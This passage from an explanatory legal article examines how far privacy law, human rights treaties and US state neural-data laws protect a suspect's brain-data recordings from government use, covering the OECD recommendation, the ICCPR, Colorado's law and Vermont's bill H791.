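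Neither the paper nor the OECD's earlier recommendation on neurotechnology, from 2019, is binding, but general privacy laws in the EU and the four American states limit the sale of personal data, even when it isn't neural. UN News (2025) claimed that manufacturers are free to sell data from headbands, watches and ear pods "without restriction". That may be true in some countries, but it isn't true in the EU or those states.

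Governments have binding obligations too, mainly under human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. The Covenant protects privacy, freedom of thought, and the right not to testify against oneself. Guterres's recommendations may influence how courts and UN bodies interpret those rights, but a suspect can't enforce the recommendations directly.

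The state laws on brain data offer her little help either, because they mostly regulate businesses. If police in Colorado obtained her headband recordings with a warrant, the state's privacy law wouldn't decide whether a prosecutor could use them. Vermont's H791 would restrict public agencies' collection and use of neural data. Of the nine bills Cooley counted, it was the only one that applied exclusively to government.
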